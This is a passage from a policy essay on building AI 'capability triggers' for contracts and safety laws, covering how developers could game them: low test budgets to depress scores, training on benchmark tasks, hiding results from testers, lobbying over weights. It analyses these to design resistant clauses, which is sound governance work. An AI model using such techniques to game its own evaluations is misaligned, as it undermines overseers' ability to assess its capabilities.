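Other parts of the theory don't apply well to capability triggers. Hernando-Veciana assumes that the manipulator pays separately for each price it distorts, but a developer can often move many test scores at once. If a larger token budget adds five points to all nine tests, the mean, median and trimmed mean all rise by five, so changing the formula doesn't make the manipulation more expensive. Traders also lose money on the trades they use to distort a price, whereas a developer saves money when it lowers its scores by testing with a small token budget. The cost of lowering a score can therefore be zero or negative.

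Honest test scores also differ because the tests measure different abilities. If a model scores 90 in coding and 30 in planning a building site, the average is not an estimate of one true ability, whereas the theory assumes that unmanipulated prices lie symmetrically around one true value. The median of nine tests could also be high even if the model completely failed four branches of engineering. The parties need to decide what the combined score should mean before they choose the formula that best resists manipulation.

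### Combining three indicators

Many triggers need only a yes or no from each indicator. Suppose three indicators each give the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, whether or not the model has the capability, and that their errors are independent. If the trigger requires all three, a false trigger needs three simultaneous errors, with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. But one error is enough to cause a missed trigger, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. If two are enough, the chance of either mistake is

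3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

The next table adds an interested party that controls one indicator. Each cell gives the rate of false triggers, then the rate of missed triggers.

| Trigger requires | All indicators honest | One always "yes" | One always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% / 27.1% | 1% / 19% | 0% / 100% |
| Any two | 2.8% / 2.8% | 19% / 1% | 1% / 19% |
| Any one | 27.1% / 0.1% | 100% / 0% | 19% / 1% |

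One corrupted indicator can always block a declaration under the all-three rule or force one under the any-one rule. It can't decide the result under the two-of-three rule by itself, but it raises one of the error rates from 2.8 to 19 percent.

The cost of forcing an outcome also depends on how many positive indicators the rule requires. Suppose corrupting the three indicators costs $5 million, $20 million and $100 million, whichever answer the party wants. Forcing a "yes" costs $5 million if the rule requires one positive indicator, $25 million if it requires two and $125 million if it requires all three. Forcing a "no" under the same rules costs $125 million, $25 million and $5 million respectively. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise when both sides might cheat, because forcing either answer costs $25 million. If only the developer can tamper and it wants a "no", requiring one resists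 tampering best, but more than a quarter of harmless models would then face a review.

These figures depend heavily on the indicators making errors independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, every rule has an error rate of 10 percent, and the second and third indicators add nothing. If they share one result half of the time and are independent otherwise, the two-of-three rule has a 6.4 percent rate for each type of error, and false triggers under the all-three rule rise from 0.1 to about 5 percent. Shared errors are likely when the same team tests a model with the same prompts and budget. Three tests that draw on the same public code also provide less evidence than three independent tests, because a model may have seen the answers to all of them.

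Repeated applications make a false trigger more likely. A developer that wants the finding and can apply every quarter has 12 chances in three years. If each application has a 2.8 percent chance of a false trigger and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.972¹², or about 29 percent. Counting only the first application would prevent this increase, but a developer whose model had really improved would then have no second chance.

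### Rigging a benchmark as bribing voters

The sums above become harder when a benchmark has dozens of tasks and compares many models. Gordienko and colleagues treat such a benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the candidate models by their scores on it. Training a model on a task's data then amounts to bribing one voter to move that model to the top of its ballot, which voting theorists call shift bribery.

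The team used that link to prove that choosing the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard for some scoring rules, including mean win rate, which averages the share of rivals a model matches or beats on each task. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This hardness offers little practical protection because, as Walsh (2010) points out in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, such proofs cover only the worst case, and manipulating an election may often be easy. Gordienko and colleagues confirm this for benchmarks of ordinary size, since standard software found exact solutions for both sets they studied.

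If a model trails the leader by an average of d points across m tasks, it has to gain m × d points in total to catch up. The developer trains it first on the tasks where it could improve most, and stops once it has gained enough. Suppose a model averages 75 on 24 tasks and the leader averages 80. The model needs 120 points, so three tasks on which it scores 60 are enough if training lifts them to 100.

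Besides the 24-task BIG-Bench Hard, the study covers MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, using results from 22 models. Under pairwise majority, a model wins if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first.

| Scoring rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 subjects (28%) | 13 tasks (54%) |
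| Median score | 23 subjects (40%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 subjects (51%) | 12 tasks (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 subjects (78%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig on both benchmarks. But the medians describe typical models, and the developers most likely to be near a capability threshold have unusually strong models. With average scores on MMLU, 14 percent of models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer. That estimate is rough (the confidence interval is 0 to 32 percent) because the sample has few developers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figure was about 1 percent.

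The analysis assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and never harms the model's performance elsewhere. Both assumptions favor the manipulator, because real leaks may help only partly and can weaken other skills. The numbers are therefore closer to a minimum for this method of cheating, and they don't cover other methods, such as better elicitation.

Another weakness of mean win rate is that a model's score depends on which rivals are in the comparison. HELM, the project that supplied the MMLU results, moved to average scores in 2025 partly for this reason. *Leaderboard Hacking (2026)* shows a similar problem on a leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head contests. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one contestant from 19th place to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places. Pairwise majority avoids this problem when comparing any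 two models, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No such cycle occurred at the top of either benchmark in Gordienko and colleagues' study. For a trigger, the parties could avoid the problem by comparing the model with a fixed group of human engineers.

The choice of scoring rule also matters less when the stakes are high. Suppose corrupting one task costs $5 million, including the risk of detection. Moving a typical model to first place on BIG-Bench Hard would then cost $65 million if models are ranked by average score and $110 million if they are ranked by mean win rate. Mean win rate raises the cost by about 70 percent, but a developer with $500 million to gain would pay either amount. To deter that developer, each of the 22 tasks would have to cost more than about $23 million to corrupt.

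### Changing the rule instead of the score

A party that finds it too expensive to change scores may try to change how they are combined. *The Benchmark Ceiling (2026)* models companies that can spend money either on improving their results or on influencing a benchmark's weights. The return on influence rises with the stakes attached to the scores and with how open the benchmark's design is to private pressure. A formula that resists false scores can therefore lead parties to try to influence the committee that writes it.

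Suppose the licence's examination has two parts, and a model scores 80 in design calculations and 40 in site planning. With equal weights its total is 60, ten points below the threshold. If the examiners give design calculations three quarters of the weight, the total becomes 70 and the licence ends. Raising the score by ten points would have cost the developer $200 million at the earlier price, so the developer would gain from persuading the examiners to change the weights if that cost less. It could do this openly, perhaps with good arguments about what engineers do, and an auditor who checked the two scores would find them correct.

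## How should a capability trigger be built?

Madhav and colleagues, writing about epidemic finance, list five qualities that a trigger needs before everyone involved will accept it:

- simple, so that the parties have an intuitive sense of when it will operate;
- transparent, so that all of them have the data and the calculation;
- objective, so that it depends on things people can measure reliably and consistently;
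- verifiable, so that someone independent can confirm whether the conditions hold;
- preagreed, so that nobody argues about the rules when the time comes.

A hurricane trigger that uses air pressure can meet all five criteria. A capability trigger will have difficulty doing so, because the criteria conflict once the measured party can influence the result. Publishing the questions makes a test transparent but lets a developer train on them. Adding indicators makes a result harder to fake, but it also makes the result harder to follow, as the World Bank found with its pandemic bonds. If the parties fix one benchmark for a ten-year contract, it will probably stop being useful long before the contract ends.

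Four of the criteria therefore need changing. Transparency should cover how the test works, while the questions stay secret until the tester retires them. Objectivity has to include sufficient testing effort, because two testers with small token budgets can get results that agree but are both too low. Verification requires access to the model. The parties should agree in advance on the condition and on how to replace a test, and expect the tests to change. Simplicity matters most in the consequences, because a firm can accept a complicated examination if it knows what will follow from each score.

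Independence should be a sixth criterion. Madhav and colleagues come close to requiring it when they ask for data from an "official, unbiased source". They also concede that international agencies, which get their figures from governments, can add quality control but not necessarily independence. An AI tester who relies on the developer's own logs has the same problem.

People who propose AI rules often put off describing measurement methods, threshold definitions and the institutions that would assess models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that an OpenAI framework describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than any of these.

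### Common floors from company wording

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to supply some of the missing measurements. From the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described in words, they derive minimum levels that outsiders could check. Any company could still adopt a stricter threshold.

For misuse, they estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. They then compare the totals with and without the model's help. They also list the evidence an auditor would need about safeguards, such as how often false identities get past customer checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the developer protects the model from theft.

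Their lowest floor for cyberattacks uses *The Last Ones*, the simulated attack on a computer network. Testers would give the model 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools, and register the number of trials in advance. The floor takes effect when the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's completion rate is above zero. No model completed the attack before 2026. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 trials and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A common floor would have treated the two models the same way, but OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5 while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview, the stronger model, to cross.

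The team uses a confidence interval to keep one lucky trial from deciding the result, but this doesn't work. With the Clopper–Pearson method they name, a single success puts the lower end above zero, however many trials are run. A model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time would therefore cross the floor in 40 percent of ten-trial tests and 92 percent of fifty-trial tests, so whoever sets the number of trials can strongly influence the result. Requiring a lower end of at least 1 percent would mean two successes in ten trials, but the same model would then fall short in more than 90 percent of ten-trial tests, so running more trials is a better remedy than making the formula stricter.

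The team's harm estimates are less well supported than the floor itself. They calculate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5 percent of what public release allows. They acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they count no benefit to defenders. For biological weapons, they reasonably decline to set a floor, because no single existing test covers the whole process, leaves room for higher scores and has been checked by several organisations.

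### Five times faster than the trend

The floor for automated AI research is the easiest to work through. It compares a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and t is its release date. The floor applies if r is at least five times the company's earlier rate, r₀, over at least three months.

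Anterola and colleagues apply this to Mythos Preview. Its score of 161 came 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's rate between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 16.4 points a year, so progress had sped up by a factor of 2.66. Mythos Preview stayed below the floor and would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. If "several months" means three, a company that meets either threshold is 12 months ahead of the old trend.

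But the floor measures only how fast a company progresses and ignores how far ahead of the trend it gets. A company that progressed at four times the old rate for a year would finish three years ahead of the trend without ever crossing the floor. Counting the months gained would work better. By that measure, Anthropic was already about seven months ahead when it released Mythos Preview, more than halfway to the 12 months that both companies' wording implies.

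The formula also depends on a release date that the developer controls. Suppose its next model gains 25 points in 100 days, or 5.6 times the old rate. If the company waits another 12 days before release, the ratio drops below five, and its staff can use the model in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues recognise this loophole and suggest outside audits to close it. The scores have a similar weakness, since Anthropic calculated them using benchmarks it chose itself. Taking the most lenient company's wording as the common minimum would also let a company lower that minimum by loosening its own policy first.

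The result for Mythos Preview is already old for this field. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress accelerated drastically starting around the summer, after Anthropic released that model. Someone should repeat the calculation with newer models and the dates on which training finished.

### The tests and the tester

If a trigger relies on a single indicator, an interested party only has to manipulate that one. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats training compute as a useful pre-screen, although developers can build highly capable models below a compute threshold. The model clause below uses compute the same way under the safety law, to determine which models the tester examines. Three tests then measure the capability, at greater expense than one: an examination, a set of complete projects that assessors mark without knowing who or what did them, and a supervised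 trial alongside practising engineers.

How the clause combines the three scores depends on who might cheat. Either side might cheat under the contract, so it uses the middle score, which works like the two-of-three rule. Under the law, the developer wants a low result, so the highest score is used.

Keeping test questions hidden and replacing them regularly prevents a model from scoring well from memory. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones. They recommend keeping a test's content private and its design public, as is done with the SAT, the American college admissions test. Secrecy is harder to maintain with AI, because a tester who uses a developer's online service sends the developer every question. So the tester needs to run the model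 on computers the developer can't monitor and use each question only once.

Keeping test questions secret makes the results harder to trust. Outsiders found the faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because anyone could read the problems. Publishing questions after their last use allows some of that scrutiny, but is not suitable for dangerous subjects. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute likewise favours stating a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive biological or cyber material. Truong and colleagues also describe an economic model in which the examiner announces two possible sets of scoring weights and picks one at random. The developer then has to spread its effort and gains less from lobbying for one set, but neither the developer nor the examiner can predict the score as easily.

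An independent tester with full access counters a developer's use of weak efforts to draw out a model's capabilities, or of a version specially tuned for the test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors access to a model's internals, its training process, records of computing use and the company's staff. They define four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the first at best. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a clause written today cannot guarantee that a developer has shown the tester its best model. Deep access also creates another place from which someone could steal the model.

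### The decider and the consequences

If the parties wait until a dispute begins to choose who will decide it, each will look for someone who favors its side. OpenAI and Microsoft risked this when they announced a panel without naming its members. Appointing and paying the panel beforehand avoids the problem, but it may mean paying people who never hear a dispute.

It also matters who pays the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first tranche. Evaluators would then have no single client to please, but pooling does little when every developer wants the same lenient result. Anthropic (2026) proposes a rating system in its Advanced AI Framework under which agencies could assign evaluators at random. Random assignment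 is the better protection, provided the list includes more than one or two competent evaluators.

Conflict-of-interest rules address the problem with the swap committees, whose members voted on contracts their own firms held. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between industry and audit work, in either direction. Such rules shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

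A deadline with a stated default prevents stalling by the side that gains when the panel makes no finding. But it can also rush the panel, and a rigid deadline can make a short delay worth a fortune, as with the cancer drug approved 36 days late. In a contract, backdating a late finding removes most of what either side could gain from delay, but a law cannot put a safeguard in place retroactively.

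With graduated consequences, $500 million no longer depends on one point, but small, routine inflation of scores becomes worthwhile. A regulator can graduate a release decision by varying who gets the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that current thresholds cover developers' duties in much more detail than who may obtain a capability, and proposes using the same thresholds to assign levels of access.

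Publishing a panel's reasons lets the parties compare decisions, which was difficult with WHO's early emergency committees. It may also reveal trade secrets or show the next developer how to get the result it wants. An appeal corrects a panel's errors but adds delay, and the Auris shareholders waited more than five years for their money. Limiting appeals to fraud, conflicts of interest and errors of procedure or arithmetic keeps them short but may leave a bad judgement in place.

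Scheduled revisions update indicators that have gone out of date. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, while the EU's AI Act allows its threshold to be updated but sets no automatic formula for doing so. But each revision gives the parties another chance to lobby for indicator weights that favour them. Running the old and new tests on the same models makes a hidden change in difficulty easier to spot.

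Penalties for bad faith have to be large, because most cheating goes undetected. If a developer would gain $500 million and has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion before cheating loses money on average. American courts generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the likely loss, so a contract has to rely more on detection and on barring developers who cheat from applying again. Heavy penalties can also make honest companies disclose less for fear of making a mistake. Brundage and colleagues would give a company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions.

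### The clause in two versions

Under the engineering licence contract, the developer gains when a finding that its model can do an engineer's work raises the price. The developer loses from the same finding under the law, which requires an outside review of such models.

| Provision | Contract | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The model on sale to the firm completes the kinds of project in Schedule A to the standard clients accept from licensed engineers. Schedule A also lists projects that do not count. | Any version the developer has trained, released or not, meets the same standard. |
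| Start | The developer may apply once a year. | Testing starts when training compute passes the pre-screen, or when the regulator orders it. |
| Indicators | The middle of three scores counts. | The highest of three scores counts. |
| Effort | The tester spends no more on computing per task than an engineer would charge. The model gets one attempt. | The tester raises the budget until scores stop rising or reach a published cap. One success in five attempts counts. |
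| Questions | The tester writes new questions for each round, keeps a reserve set and publishes used questions. | The same, except that the tester never publishes dangerous material. |
| Tester | The panel draws a tester by lot and pays it from a fund that both sides fill at signing. The tester has full access to the model. | The regulator draws a tester by lot and pays it from a levy on developers. The tester has full access to all versions, records and staff. |
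| Decider | Both sides name three panel members and two substitutes at signing, on a fixed annual fee. | The regulator appoints three members and two substitutes for fixed terms, on a fixed salary. |
| Conflicts | Members and testers may not own shares in, or work for, either side, its rivals or its insurers for two years before and after. | The same, for all developers the law covers. |
| Burden | The developer must show that the model has the capability. | The developer must show that the model lacks it. |
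| Deadline and default | After 60 days without a finding, the price stays the same. The panel backdates any later increase to the application. | After 60 days without a finding, the review duty applies. That duty lapses after another 90 days unless a court extends it. |
| Consequence | The price rises evenly as the score goes from 50 to 90. It never falls. | At 40, the developer notifies the regulator. At 60, it needs an outside review before release. At 80, it also needs one before internal use. |
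| Reasons | The panel publishes scores, votes and reasons within 14 days. | The same, including when it requires no review. |
| Appeal | Either side may appeal once, on limited grounds. Disputed money goes to a neutral account. | A court hears appeals quickly. The duties apply in the meantime. |
| Revision | The panel replaces tests every year, but not the condition. It also replaces any test that becomes unusable. | The regulator also reviews the score levels every year. No change applies to a model already under test. |
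| Bad faith | A developer that misleads the tester repays the increase and cannot apply for two years. A firm that obstructs a test pays for a new one and any loss it caused. | The regulator fines the developer a share of global revenue, and the duties for a score of 80 apply until a new test. |

The developer bears the burden of proof in both versions, but under the contract it must prove that the system has the capability, and under the law that it does not. An unclear result leaves the contract price unchanged, because the developer is the one asking to change it. The same result leads to a review under the law, because the developer holds the evidence and other people would bear the harm. The rules on versions, attempts and scores reverse for the same reason.

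The highest-score rule will also send harmless models to review, so the lowest step requires only a notice. The 90-day limit protects developers from a regulator that never decides. Anthropic's framework includes a similar option for emergencies, where an agency's restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. In both cases, a slow court could let a dangerous model through.

The law is also designed for developers who want to avoid the finding, but a leading developer might accept a review that delays its competitors longer than itself. The law's highest-score rule would make it easier to cause such a delay, since one inflated test score is enough to trigger the finding for a rival's model. Drawing testers by lot and barring those with ties to any developer would help, but neither rule would stop a leading developer from lobbying for tests that take its rivals longer to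 complete.

### Five test cases

Madhav and colleagues warn against building a trigger around the most recent event, so the draft trigger needs to be tested on several kinds of trouble. The scores in the test cases are invented.

Suppose the developer claims the capability early, announcing that its model scored 92 on an engineering examination and applying for a higher price. The independent scores are 74 on the hidden examination, 48 on the projects and 41 in the trial. The middle score is 48, so the price doesn't change. An examination alone, with the old threshold of 70, would have ended the licence. The law uses the highest score, 74, so the model needs an outside review before release. The two outcomes are compatible because the price depends on what the firm can use, while the review depends on what the model might do. Each version should state that its finding has no effect under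 the other, or lawyers will use one panel's finding to challenge the other's.

**A suppressed result.** Suppose the developer's staff reach a score of 66 with a new set of tools before a safety test and do not report it. If the tester finds the result in the company's records, the review goes ahead and the developer pays a fine. If not, the tester may still get a score above 60 on its own. But if it can reach only 57 without the tools, the model escapes review. The clause cannot prevent this until deeper audits become feasible. Protecting employees who report such results would probably help more than adding another test. Under the contract, the developer has no reason to hide a high score. The firm might hide its records of successful projects, but the price doesn't depend on them.

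If someone sells the examination questions and the model's score on them jumps from 55 to 85, while its other scores remain 58 and 52, the middle score rises from 55 to 58. That is worth $37.5 million to the developer at $12.5 million a point. If the price followed the examination alone, the leak would be worth $375 million. The law uses the highest score, which is now 85, so a harmless model faces the strictest duties. A rival could leak the questions to cause this. The law therefore needs another sentence that lets the panel discard a leaked test and use the reserve questions within 30 days.

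If one panel member resigns and the other two disagree, a substitute takes the empty seat, which settles most deadlocks. If the substitute abstains, the contract price stays the same after 60 days, and backdating leaves the firm little to gain from prolonging the argument. Under the law, the review duty applies for another 90 days. A government that favours the developer could leave the seats empty until that period ends, while a hostile one could use an empty panel to delay every release. Letting a court fill a vacancy after two weeks would limit both tactics.

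**A model can pass several thresholds at once.** If a developer's previous model scored 35 and its next one scores 85 on all three tests, the new model passes the law's thresholds of 40, 60 and 80 together. The developer might argue that it only has to give notice first, so the law should state that the highest step applies immediately and includes the duties below it. A harder problem is that nobody has prepared safeguards for a model at 80, and staff may already have used it. Tests during training would give some warning. Under the contract, the price rises at once by seven eighths of the full amount. The firm could ask for a limit on each year's increase, but the developer would presumably charge for it.

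### Doing without a finding

A well-designed trigger costs money, and a simpler arrangement may be better. OpenAI and Microsoft eventually chose dates instead, and most companies in their position probably should too.

Suppose the engineering licence ends on a fixed date in 2029. If a capable model arrives a year before that date, the firm gets a year of cheap engineering, and if it arrives a year after, the developer gets its higher price too soon. Either error moves money from one company to the other, and they can allow for that risk when they set the price. A trigger adds fees for tests, panels and lawyers, which are lost to both companies. It is worth those fees only if the parties disagree strongly about timing, or if one of them could not survive a badly timed date.

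Continuous payments can rise as a model becomes more useful, without anyone having to define capability or set a threshold that a party could push a score across. For each piece of work it accepts, the firm might pay the developer 10 percent of what an engineer would have charged. If an engineer would have charged $2,000 a task, 500 tasks would cost the firm $100,000 and 50,000 tasks would cost $10 million. The firm could under-report its use or send work elsewhere, much as a buyer can neglect a product to avoid an earnout. But accountants know how to check invoices and usage records, while nobody has much experience judging whether a model is equivalent to an engineer.

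Neither alternative transfers well to safety, since the people harmed by a late safeguard did not agree to a price for it. A fixed wait after training is more promising, because it can apply to every large model without anyone having to determine what the model can do. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the effect of such a wait in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, assuming developers could not use a new model for their own AI research during it. In the forecasting model they use, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

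The estimate depends on one forecasting model, and it measures how much the wait would slow progress. A wait also gives time for testing. If every model above the compute pre-screen had to wait 60 days, the panel could do its work in that period, and a developer would gain no time by obstructing the panel. After the wait, the regulator would still need a finding to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. It could avoid this by always requiring the strongest safeguards for every large model, but then a harmless large model would face the same requirements as a dangerous one, and a small but dangerous model would face none.
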